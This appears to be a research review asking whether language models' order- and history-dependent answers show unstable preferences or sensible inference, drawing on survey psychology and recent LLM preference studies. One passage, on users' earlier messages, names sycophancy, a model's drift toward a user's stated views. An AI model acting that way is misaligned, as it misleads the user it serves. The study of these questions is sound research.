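# Do context-dependent answers from language models show incoherence or reasonable inference from context?

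## Order and history effects, and why they can be read in different ways

An order effect is a change in answers caused by the order of the questions, or of the options within a question. Survey researchers have studied order effects in people for decades, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show them too. Models also show history effects, in which something said or done earlier in a conversation changes a later answer. Both effects matter to researchers who ask models what they prefer or value. Suppose a model ranks one outcome above another in one conversation and below it in the next. Some researchers conclude that the model has no stable preference between the two, meaning no ranking that stays the same when nothing relevant to the choice has changed. Others reply that the earlier text was relevant, or that people's preferences are much the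 same.

### The Clinton and Gore poll

A Gallup poll of 6–7 September 1997 gives a well-known human example, which Wang and Busemeyer (2013) describe in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*. Interviewers asked half of the 1,002 respondents whether they generally thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then asked the same about Al Gore, his vice president. The other half got the same two questions in the opposite order. These are the shares who said yes:

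| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Gap | 18 points | 3 points |

The two halves contained different people, so the poll does not show any individual changing an answer. But with about 500 people in each half, the standard error of a difference is roughly three points, so chance alone would rarely produce shifts of seven and eight points.

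Perhaps many respondents had no firm view of either man's honesty and were easily swayed by the earlier question. Or perhaps, knowing by then that the pollster was interested in both men, they took the second question to mean something slightly different from what it would mean alone. It is not obvious what that would be. If they had taken it as a request to compare the two men, Gore's lead should have grown, but the two ratings moved closer together. They might instead have carried over the standard of honesty they had just applied, or thought of the two men as one administration. Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, favor another account, in which respondents had no ready-made opinion in memory and formed one when asked, with the first question providing context for the second.

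The four percentages are consistent with any of these explanations. But a full account would also have to explain why the share of people giving opposite answers about the two men barely differed between the orders, as Kang (2026) notes in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*.

Gallup's own analyst, David Moore, had the same difficulty with a later poll. His *Which Administration Is More Culpable for Terrorist Attacks?* compared answers about whether the Bush and Clinton administrations had done all that could be expected to prevent terrorist attacks. For Bush, 48% said yes when that question came first and 35% when it followed the one about Clinton. Clinton's figures hardly changed (34% and 30%). Moore wrote that the reason could not be determined from the data. He guessed that people compared Clinton with the sitting president whichever question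 came first, whereas people who were asked about Bush first were thinking of the surprise of the attacks. He suggested a follow-up question asking people to compare the two administrations directly.

### What a chat model answers from

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The context window is the text the model can read when it produces its next answer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, the input to each turn of a chat is the whole conversation so far plus the new message, and the reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. Most of Anthropic's recent models have room for a million tokens, so an ordinary conversation fits in full. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software may drop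 the oldest turns or replace them with a summary.

The model keeps no separate record of the chat. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as independent and stateless, so a program, either the developer's or the company's, has to supply the earlier turns with each request. A developer can therefore write a turn and label it as the model's. In OpenAI's example, a knock-knock joke, the programmer writes the assistant's "Who's there?" and the model continues from there.

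In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write a model's reply as r_t = f(q_t, H_{t−1}), where r_t is the reply at turn t, q_t is the current question, and H_{t−1} is the list of earlier questions and replies. Different histories are different inputs to f, so in general there is no reason for the outputs to match. A model that ignored earlier turns could not hold a conversation. Some dependence on context is therefore necessary, and the disagreement is over which kinds are a fault.

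### What "preference" means here

Researchers who speak of a model's preferences are usually describing its behavior. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use the word to mean dispositions to choose one thing over another, which lets them set aside whether models are conscious or feel pleasure. They offered 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model pick one and start on it, so the choice had a modest consequence.

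*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) expresses the idea mathematically. When a model has to answer with a single token, it picks option i with probability exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j), where u_i is the raw score that the network assigns to the label of option i. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe human choices, with u_i representing how useful the option is to the chooser. One can therefore treat the scores as utilities without supposing that the model feels anything. But each score belongs to a label in a particular prompt, so it can depend on the label's position as well as on the option it represents. The paper therefore distinguishes coherence about economic content from invariance to economically irrelevant features.

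### Four kinds of change

People often conflate four kinds of changes to a model's context, but the changes differ considerably in what information they could reasonably convey.

The simplest order effect comes from swapping the options within one question. In ordinary life, position can mean something, since people often put their best suggestion first. When an experiment shuffles the options, their position carries no information about them, but it can still have a large effect on a model's answers. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report in *QSTN* that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, picked the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. With the options reversed, that model gave fully robust answers only 8% of the time, compared with 50% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the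 response scale moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparable effects in human surveys are generally modest.

Wang and colleagues also found large position biases in several of their language models. To correct for them, they randomized the order of the options and fitted a statistical model with a separate term for position. In a model of this type, the log-odds of choosing X over Y are (β_X − β_Y) + α when X comes first and (β_X − β_Y) − α when it comes second. The β terms measure how strongly the language model favors each option, and α measures how strongly it favors whichever option comes first. Suppose the β difference is 0.5 and α is 1. The language model then picks X about 82% of the time when X comes first and about 38% of the time when it comes second. A researcher who tested only one order would report a clear preference, but its direction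 would depend on which order they used. Averaging the two log-odds gives back 0.5, but part of the disagreement is over whether that 0.5 counts as a preference.

Changing the order of the questions is different because people ask questions for a purpose. An earlier question can indicate what subject the asker has in mind, which contrast matters, or how to interpret a vague word in the next question. It supplies little or no evidence about the subject itself. For example, people learn nothing about Gore's character from hearing Clinton's name. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested question order in an experiment on affordable housing that asked about a near location and a far one. Swapping the two questions shifted the estimated effect of proximity in all four models shown, while the shift in the human data was close to zero. The study did not compare models with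 people directly, so it does not establish that the models were more sensitive to order.

The user's earlier messages vary the most in how much they should affect the answer. They may contain a fact that ought to change it, such as a budget, an allergy or the purpose of a report. They may contain only the user's opinion, which is good evidence about the user but often poor evidence about the question. Researchers call a model's drift toward the user's stated views sycophancy. The messages may also be irrelevant. A history effect of this kind is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the user said. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options under eight framings. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed. One of the framings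 that divided the models most emphasized long-term thinking, which a sensible assistant might well take as a hint about what the user wants.

A model's own earlier answers seem to be the least informative kind of context, because the same network produced them from the same text, so they add no outside evidence. They can still be useful, because they may record the result of some reasoning and the user may have relied on them. How much of that reasoning stays in the context window depends on the software. Anthropic's system keeps the reasoning from earlier turns for some Claude models and removes it for others, leaving only the conclusion.

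Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolates this last case by writing the earlier answer into the conversation. The model gets a question, such as whether chess is a sport, then a Yes or No entered as its own reply, then a different question, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The two versions of the conversation differ only in the Yes or No, which is a single token. The effect is distinct from sycophancy because nobody in the conversation asks for consistency. The experimenter chooses the earlier answer, so it may not match what the model would have said.

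Without a design like that, question order and earlier answers usually change together. In the 1997 poll, people who heard the Clinton question first had also just answered it, so we cannot separate the effect of hearing the question from the effect of answering it.

### New conversations and sequential ones

The same problem comes up whenever someone gives a model a questionnaire. Kreutner and colleagues distinguish three ways to do it. In single-item presentation, each question starts a new conversation. In sequential presentation, the questions are asked one at a time in the same conversation, with the earlier questions and answers still visible to the model. In a battery, the model gets all the questions at once and answers them in a single reply. Asking Llama-3.3-70B sixteen questions took 4,288 input tokens per simulated respondent in single-item presentation and 8,216 in sequential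 presentation, because the software had to resend the growing conversation with each question.

Asking each question in a new conversation rules out effects of question order and of the model's own earlier answers, but not of option order. It also removes context that is present in most real use, and it is not clear that it gives better answers. Kreutner and colleagues had ten models imitate 7,530 respondents to an American election survey, who had rated their feelings toward various groups from 0 to 100. For Llama-3.3-70B, asking the questions together as a battery brought the distribution of answers within subgroups about 8% closer to the real one than new conversations did, while accuracy for individuals hardly changed. A small Gemma model did best with new conversations.

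Sandhan and colleagues gave seven models, all now old, a 120-item personality inventory, both in new conversations and with the model's earlier answers in view. When the experimenters reworded the answer options, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same score in all three runs on about 12% of items in new conversations and on 70% with its earlier answers in view. Having a history made its answers more consistent from one run to the next, but it also markedly shifted the model's personality profile. Someone who looked at only one of these comparisons could conclude that the model was quite stable or quite unstable, depending on which one they looked at.

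Even in a new conversation, the question itself is context. *Don't Ask* (2026) tracked models' internal activity with a statistical readout called a probe, and found that asking for a numerical rating moved the readout by a similar amount whatever the rating was about.

### Three readings, and what hangs on them

On the incoherence reading, order and history effects show that a model lacks stable preferences. On the inference reading, they can be sensible responses to information in the context about the facts, the task or what the question means. On the construction reading, many preferences do not exist until someone asks for them, and the answerer then forms them from more lasting values and whatever the context brings to mind. The same reading need not apply to every case. An answer that changes when the options are reordered is much harder to defend as inference than one that changes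 after the user mentions a budget.

The choice matters most to anyone who reports a model's values from a single test. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairwise choices, sometimes as bare questions and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ordering of 50 outcomes across categories was stable across these framings, but the exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A researcher who had used only one framing would have reported its exchange rates as the model's own.

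If the incoherence reading is right, we learn little about the model from such a rate, and the researcher should not present it as one of the model's values. On the inference reading, the rate may be sound, but it should be labeled as describing what the model does in a particular context, such as writing a news article. Someone who accepts the construction reading would report the spread across contexts and look for signs of more lasting values in the ordering that stayed the same. Removing the context does not avoid the choice between these readings. When Trhlik and colleagues had the models rank 15 countries, all five models leaned further toward the Global North (broadly, the richer industrialized countries) under the bare question than they did on average across the five settings, so a test with no surrounding task would have placed them near one end of their range.

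## The case that shifting answers show a lack of stable preferences

We attribute preferences to people partly because doing so helps us predict what they will do. If a friend prefers tea to coffee, we expect her to choose tea tomorrow and in a different café, unless something about the occasion gives her a reason not to. Researchers who see shifting answers as incoherence apply this standard to language models. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that we have no basis for trusting an agent if we cannot tell from its choice in one situation what it will choose in a related one, even if each choice looks reasonable by itself.

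The argument runs as follows:

1. A preference explains an agent's choices and helps to predict its choices in new situations.
2. It can do so only if equivalent presentations of the same choice receive the same answer. This rule is the invariance principle.
3. Language models often answer differently when the presentation changes in a way that has no bearing on the choice.
4. Those answers therefore do not express a stable preference.

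The argument depends heavily on whether the presentations are equivalent. Two questions can have the same logical content and still lead a reasonable listener to different conclusions about what the asker wants. People who interpret shifting answers as incoherence therefore rely most on changes that carry no information, such as the order of two shuffled options. Even then, a shift may not show that the model lacks stable preferences. The model might have stable preferences in general but none between those two options, or it might have a preference that the answer format distorts.

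### Order effects in hiring and color choices

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested whether the order of options affects models' choices in two tasks. The researchers asked three small models to pick the stronger candidate from pairs of résumés and the better color for a child's room from pairs of paint colors. Hiring is a realistic, high-stakes use. The color task is trivial by comparison, but it has no candidate names or genders that might affect the choice.

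The résumés covered four professions at four levels of quality. The colors also came in four levels, and for Claude 3 Haiku these ran from robin's egg blue and sky blue down to black and hot pink. The researchers paired options from the same level and chose pairs in which neither option won consistently. Their results therefore show how order affects close comparisons, and would overstate its effect on comparisons in general.

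The table shows the share of résumé comparisons in which each model picked the candidate listed first. Each résumé came first in half of the trials, so a model that ignored order would score 50% in every cell, even if one résumé was much better than the other.

| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
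| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favored the first candidate when both were excellent and the second when both were weak. They shifted the same way when choosing between colors, although the point where they switched varied by model. A larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, also shifted, picking the first color 91% of the time at the highest level and 16%, 4% and 2% of the time at the other three.

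Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with a standard it absorbed in training, which would inflate good options and penalize poor ones. They concede that this does not easily explain why GPT-4o-mini sometimes favored the middle of three options. With randomness turned off, it picked the middle color in every trial at the second-lowest level.

Position affected GPT-4o-mini's choices much more than gender did. When one candidate was a man and the other a woman, the model chose whoever was in its favored position about 93% of the time, and chose the woman about 55% of the time. Shuffling the order would not remove the problem for any individual applicant, because it only randomizes who benefits.

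This is strong evidence for the third step of the argument because the two prompts contain the same two résumés and the same instruction. If a recruiter gave Claude 3 Haiku two weak résumés, its answer would depend mostly on which one was listed second.

### Whether a position habit can express indifference

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains such results differently. The study asked models to choose between two outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and to reply only with "A" or "B". A model with no preference has no way to indicate that, so it might default to always picking A, for example, and the order effect would then express indifference.

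In their example, GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car and picked whichever option was labeled A in both orders, so it chose the money once and the car once. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. The order effect appeared at an amount between these two clear preferences, where one would expect indifference.

To allow for this, they ask every question in both orders and pool the answers. A model that always says A then counts as choosing each outcome half the time, just as if it had tossed a coin. They fit the pooled answers with a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

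P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the pooled answers came from a muddle of conflicting choices, no set of utilities would predict new ones well. Mazeika and colleagues report that pooling gave markedly better predictions of choices they had held back, across a wide range of models. They call this strong evidence that order effects represent indifference. They also found few cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples formed one.

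The better fit does show that order-driven pairs behave like near ties, which agrees with a result in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where position bias was concentrated in choices between options of similar utility. But a model can still have a slight preference in a near tie, and pooling the two orders can hide it. Suppose a model leans toward X by 0.1 in log-odds and toward whichever option comes first by 1. It will pick X about 75% of the time when X comes first and 29% when it comes second. Pooling gives 52%, which is hard to distinguish from indifference. If the software always takes the likelier answer, pooling gives exactly 50% and the lean toward X disappears from the data.

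The car example has the same limitation. If GPT-4o prefers more money to less and also picked A in both orders at $3,500, it could not be exactly indifferent at both prices. Either it would have a weak preference that position overrides, or it would have no ranking of cars against amounts of money in that range.

### When order leads to the inferior option

Yin and colleagues found a way to separate ties from weak preferences, using a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software takes the model's likeliest token almost every time. At temperature 1, the setting behind the table above, it samples tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. Let P_t(a) be the share of trials in which the model picks a over b at temperature t, with both orders equally common. They sort pairs like this:

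- The preference for a is robust if P_0(a) is close to 1 and P_1(a) is above 0.5.
- It is fragile if P_0(a) is close to 0.5 but P_1(a) is above 0.5.
- The model is indifferent if P_0(a) is close to 0.5 and P_1(a) equals 0.5.

They explain with an example why randomness can reveal a preference. Option a is worth 5 to the model, option b is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Without randomness, whichever option comes first wins, so the pair looks like a tie. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is also added to the first option's value, a wins 62.5% of the time when a is first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when b is first. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of trials, so the preference for b becomes visible.

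At temperature 0, all twelve color pairs (three models at four quality levels) looked like ties, because each model picked the same position at least 98% of the time. But in 600 answers per pair at temperature 1, the model picked one color significantly more often than the other in eight of the twelve pairs. The same was true of five of twelve résumé pairs. In these cases, a model at temperature 0 will pick the less preferred option whenever it is in the favored position.

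"Inferior" here means that the model itself chose the option less often when asked repeatedly, and most of the margins were small. GPT-4o-mini never favored an option by more than 57% to 43%. Llama 3 8B had the largest margins, preferring one mediocre résumé to another by 66% to 34% and hot pink to burgundy by 65% to 35%. The other eleven pairs showed no significant preference, so the indifference reply may well be right about them. At a 5% threshold, 24 tests would produce about one false positive by chance, so chance cannot account for the thirteen significant results.

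A fixed default also doesn't fully explain why a model would pick the first of two good résumés but the second of two bad ones. A fixed default would predict a lean toward the same position throughout, as in the data of Mazeika and colleagues, where GPT-4o tended to pick A in all its low-confidence choices and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B.

But the same test counts against the most sweeping version of the incoherence reading. It works only because repeated sampling finds a consistent lean. Yin and colleagues themselves describe fragile preferences as genuine, and they recommend repeated queries at a higher temperature to recover them.

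### Looking for cycles with slightly better options

If the order of the options were the only problem, averaging over both orders should leave a coherent ranking, and some evidence suggests it does. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, relabeled the options or put the questions after long stretches of unrelated software-engineering text. But two rankings of hundreds of outcomes can be highly correlated and still order many pairs differently, especially pairs of similar value.

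Ajayi and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab (MINT), looked for reversals of this kind. They took 100 outcomes from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing one property. For example, the versions of "a human is happy for ten minutes" ranged from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. When shown two versions of the same outcome, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

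The researchers then compared every version with 30 fixed outcomes, using 20 trials per pair, half in each order. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A itself. If it then prefers B to A+, its preferences form a cycle. To avoid this, the share of trials that the ladder outcome wins against B should never fall as the outcome improves:

p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ … ≤ p_7.

On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this condition. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a model without chat training, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. In an example from MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a web summary of the study, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator's life. At two steps up the ladder, increasing the person's happiness made the model less likely to choose it.

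Larger models did not reliably score higher. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%. Reasoning improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, raising the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

A habit of picking the first option cannot directly produce these drops, because each version appeared equally often in both positions. Indifference does not explain them well either, because a model that clearly prefers A to B, and A+ to A, should not be indifferent between A+ and B.

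However, the condition is very strict. A sequence fails if the better version wins even one fewer trial out of 20 than the worse one, and many such drops are not cycles. If A beats B in 95% of trials and A+ beats it in 85%, the model still usually prefers both to B. The failure rate of about 40% therefore overstates the number of cycles. A curve that moved in only one direction fitted the win rates closely, with an average R² of 0.93, so the departures from order were mostly small. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to tell some neighboring steps apart. They also report that the models' choices were usually decisive, with win rates near 0 or 1, which makes it harder to dismiss the drops as noise between near ties.

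These results probably differ from the 1% figure for cycles because the triples were chosen differently. Three outcomes picked at random from a varied list will usually differ a lot in value, whereas A and A+ are close by design. So a model may have a broadly coherent ranking that is too coarse to handle small improvements.

### Whether money valuations fit one utility function

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for amounts of money instead of forcing a choice. They gave six models a description of a customer's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In one kind of question, the model stated the most the customer would pay for an item. In the other, it saw two items with prices and stated how much the second price would have to change for the customer to be indifferent between them.

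If both kinds of answer come from one set of values, they have to agree. Suppose a model says that the customer would pay up to $300 for a room priced at $250, and up to $400 for another priced at $320. The first room is then a bargain by $50 and the second by $80. Asked directly, the model should say that the second price could rise by $30. In general, if U(x) is the most the customer would pay for item x, the answer for items x and y at prices p and q should be

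[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

Each of the six models answered 300 questions 15 times. The researchers split the questions into nine groups and tested whether a single utility function, meaning an assignment of a value to each item, could reproduce a model's average answers. They rejected a single utility function in all nine groups for five of the models, and in four groups for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B. The test made no assumption about how the features of a flight or a room combine into its value, so an overly simple theory of preferences cannot explain the rejections. With the best possible fit, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels.

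With enough data, a test like this can reject a utility function over a trivial discrepancy, so how often the disagreement would change a decision matters more. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question favored opposite items in 2.1% to 12.5% of the 48 comparisons, by more than random variation could explain. Indifference does not explain these reversals well, since a model could express it by answering zero.

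The study has some limits as evidence about a model's own preferences. The models were estimating what somebody else would pay. The calculation also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the customer whatever they buy, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget. The model always stated a change to the second price, so a general tendency to give high or low answers for that price could explain some of the disagreement. Ford and colleagues did not give the questions to people, and they note that people's stated valuations also depend on how they are asked.

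### Whether ratings predict later choices

A preference that a model states in one setting should help predict what it chooses in another. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) tested this on 5,144 situations, including everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI. Thirty-five configurations of open models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote their own answers.

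The researchers scored each choice as 1 if the model picked the response it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the other and 0.5 if the ratings were equal, then subtracted 0.5 from the average. A score of 0 would mean the ratings predicted choices no better than chance, and 0.5 would mean they predicted every choice. Among the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the median was 0.228, equivalent to a correct prediction about 73% of the time, with ties counting as half. The score was positive for all 17 in each of the four sets of situations, but only ten passed all of the study's checks on coverage, statistical significance and consistency.

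The models' ratings predicted their choices in all four sets, which would not happen if the models had no lasting preferences. But the ratings predicted only about three choices in four, so they are a poor substitute for observing the choices. The ratings matched free answers less closely. When the researchers scored the ratings, choices and free answers for the values they expressed, such as security or achievement, the median rank correlation between a model's ratings and its choices was 0.73. Between its ratings and its free answers it was 0.43, although this second figure depends heavily on the scoring software.

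Order affected choices in all 18 configurations where Chetvergov and colleagues could test for it, but the rate of choosing the first option always stayed within 16 percentage points of 50%. The effect was far smaller than in the résumé experiment, perhaps because these pairs were not chosen to be closely matched. The models also strongly preferred their own free answers to the prepared ones. This preference may have little to do with values, since models often preferred their own answer even when the values it expressed no longer matched their ratings.

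### Whether the fault lies in the answer format

Another reply accepts that the answers are inconsistent but attributes this to the response format. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that answering "yes" to a yes/no question such as "do you approve?" combines endorsing a course of action, saying a particular word and picking the option listed in a particular position in the prompt. A bias toward any of these can change the answer without changing the moral judgment.

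Huang put twenty moral dilemmas to ten commercial models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. To measure the underlying judgment without a yes/no question, he had each model rate a course of action and its alternative separately, then took the difference between the ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. He did this with 24 versions of the rating question, varying the wording, the numerical scale and which end of the scale was favorable. The estimates differed little between versions, with a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration.

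The yes/no answers were much less steady. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses a course of action when "yes" is the endorsing answer ("do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability when "no" is ("do you oppose?"). Then

b = p₊ − p₋ and z = p₊ + p₋ − 1,

where b measures the pull of the answer format and z the judgment that remains once the pull cancels out. If p₊ is 0.2 and p₋ is 0.9, for example, b is −0.7 and z is 0.1, so the model slightly favors the action despite a strong pull toward "no". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b averaged −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first. Huang traced −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to a pull toward the option listed last.

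This comparison does not detect a problem that other models had. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no pull toward either "yes" or "no". But when Huang replaced those words with neutral letters and varied which letter meant which, the model showed a pull of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. Every configuration showed at least one of these effects. More reasoning reduced some of them and left others in place, so they are not just defects of older models.

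The effects were largest where the model's ratings put it close to undecided. Huang describes the pattern with the formula

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the underlying judgment, m is the pull of the format and s controls how gradually the answer switches from one side to the other. When θ is large compared with m, both forms of the question get the same verdict. When it is small, the format decides. Huang also let models answer in their own words and had other models classify the decisions. The results agreed well with the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

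This is good evidence that an inconsistent pair of yes/no answers can come from a model with a steady judgment, but it does not explain the other findings. The MINT comparisons involved no yes/no question, and averaging over both orders cancels any constant bias toward a letter or position. The money questions involved neither yes/no answers nor choices. Huang's ratings agreed across variations of one kind of question, whereas Ford and colleagues found conflicts between different kinds. The STONIC results also suggest that a rating can be a limited guide to choices.

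The case of the inferior options is more complicated, because Huang's formula describes it rather well. The lean that Yin and colleagues found over 600 trials corresponds to θ, and the pull of position to m. Llama 3 8B would then have a steady, weak preference for hot pink over burgundy, which the order of the options overrides. But at temperature 0 the model still takes burgundy nearly every time burgundy comes second, against its own preference. That violates the invariance principle, and neither indifference nor a steady underlying judgment makes it a good choice. The failure is between options the model values almost equally. In the same study, the models reliably picked colors from one quality level over colors from the level below, so they had preferences about larger differences.

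## The case that earlier turns carry information

The invariance principle applies only to equivalent presentations, and in ordinary conversation two ways of asking a question are often not equivalent. People choose their words and questions for reasons, and a listener can often learn something from those choices. On the inference reading, an agent that ignored this information would give worse answers.

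Psychologists developed much of the argument in studies of people, especially studies of framing effects, in which people judge the same thing differently depending on how it is described.

### Why the same facts can carry different information

"75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent descriptions of ground beef, meaning that each entails the other, yet people rate the beef more favorably when it is described as 75% lean. According to Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), a common explanation is that "lean" has more positive associations, which would make the difference a bias.

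Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that responding differently to two logically equivalent descriptions is irrational only if the descriptions are also information equivalent. Two descriptions are information equivalent when the speaker's choice between them tells a listener nothing relevant to the listener's own choice.

A listener never receives a bare fact. She learns that a particular speaker described it in a particular way. "The cup is half full" is logically equivalent to "the cup is half empty", but the fact that someone chose the first phrase is not equivalent to the fact that someone chose the second. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, put this mathematically. Let C be a background fact that matters to the listener's choice, and suppose that a speaker choosing between wordings A and B is more likely to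 choose A when C is true:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C).

By Bayes' rule, it follows that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B"),

so someone who hears A should think C more likely than someone who hears B. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

One of their experiments shows that logically equivalent reports can support quite different conclusions. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black side, and others had the reverse. When black came up exactly three times, 83% of those with the mostly white die reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. Suppose everyone else reported the number of white rolls, and a listener initially thinks the two dice are equally likely. After hearing "black three times out of six", the listener should put the chance of a mostly white die at 0.83 / (0.83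 + 0.36), or about 70%. After hearing "white three times out of six", the listener should put it at 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%.

Listeners use such hints, apparently without trying to. In another experiment, each participant had two clear cups, one full of water and one empty. The experimenter asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup and then to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked spot. When asked for a half-empty cup, participants were more likely to choose the one that had started out full. A questionnaire afterwards showed that they had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

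Wording can also convey an attitude. In a study by other researchers, people playing supervisors gave a research team more money after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie studied the speaker's side. Their participants read about a team that was either outstanding or hopeless, then filled in blanks to describe its record to a supervisor. The success rate was the same in both versions, since the outstanding team took on very difficult projects, but participants were much more likely to mention successes when the team was outstanding. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think that the speaker admires the team, and giving it more money is a sensible response.

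These experiments do not establish that the inference causes the change in people's judgments. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes a basketball study that comes closer. One group rated a player more highly when told he "made 40%" of his shots than when told he "missed 60%". A second group guessed how a typical player performs, and guessed lower after reading "made" than after reading "missed". A third group saw both of the player's percentages alongside a guess from someone in the second group. Their ratings shifted in much the same way as the first group's, although they had not been given a one-sided description of the player. In a follow-up experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, showed a much smaller effect, but they were as susceptible as anyone else to the framing of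 a medical treatment. This suggests that pleasant associations with "made" are not the whole explanation, since they should have affected basketball experts as much as everyone else.

Even so, the information in a description justifies a different answer only if it bears on the question. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, imagines a customer rating how well a dress fits. The shop assistant may call it "the yellow one" or "the Givenchy one". The customer learns the brand from the second description but nothing about the fit, so a higher rating would be snobbery.

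### How an earlier question changes a later one

Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to follow four maxims. Speakers should be clear, stay relevant, give as much information as the listener needs but no more, and say nothing they believe is false or lack evidence for. *Judgement in a Social Context* (Schwarz, 1993) argues that people bring the same expectations to surveys and experiments. Researchers often break the maxims, for instance by deliberately presenting useless information, but participants have no reason to suspect this.

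Schwarz, Fritz Strack and a colleague tested this by asking German students for their opinion of a made-up "educational contribution". Some students had just estimated what Americans pay in tuition fees, and others had just estimated how much money the Swedish government gives its students. The students who had estimated the Swedish grants were more favorable. When the researchers asked what an educational contribution was, the students gave definitions that fit the question they had answered earlier. The two groups answered differently because they had understood the question differently.

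A better-known experiment used questions that everybody understands. Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage or relationship and with their life overall, varying which question came first. In some versions, a joint introduction presented the two questions as a pair. In others, the general question came with an explicit instruction to include the relationship or leave it out. Some participants also answered questions about work and leisure before the one about their relationship. The table shows the correlation between the two satisfaction ratings, with about 50 people in each condition.

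| Order and wording | Relationship question only | Work, leisure and relationship questions |
|---|---|---|
| Life as a whole asked first | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Life as a whole asked last | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Asked last, with a joint introduction | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Asked last, "include your relationship" | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Asked last, "apart from your relationship" | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Schwarz attributes the rise in the correlation from 0.32 to 0.67 to memory. People who had just thought about their relationship were more likely to consider it when judging their life as a whole, which doesn't require inferring what the question means. But the joint introduction brought the correlation down to 0.18, almost exactly what the researchers got by telling people to leave the relationship out. People seem to have reasoned that the interviewer already knew about their relationship and must now be asking about everything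 else. The introduction had no such effect after three specific questions, presumably because people take a general question at the end of a list as a request to sum up.

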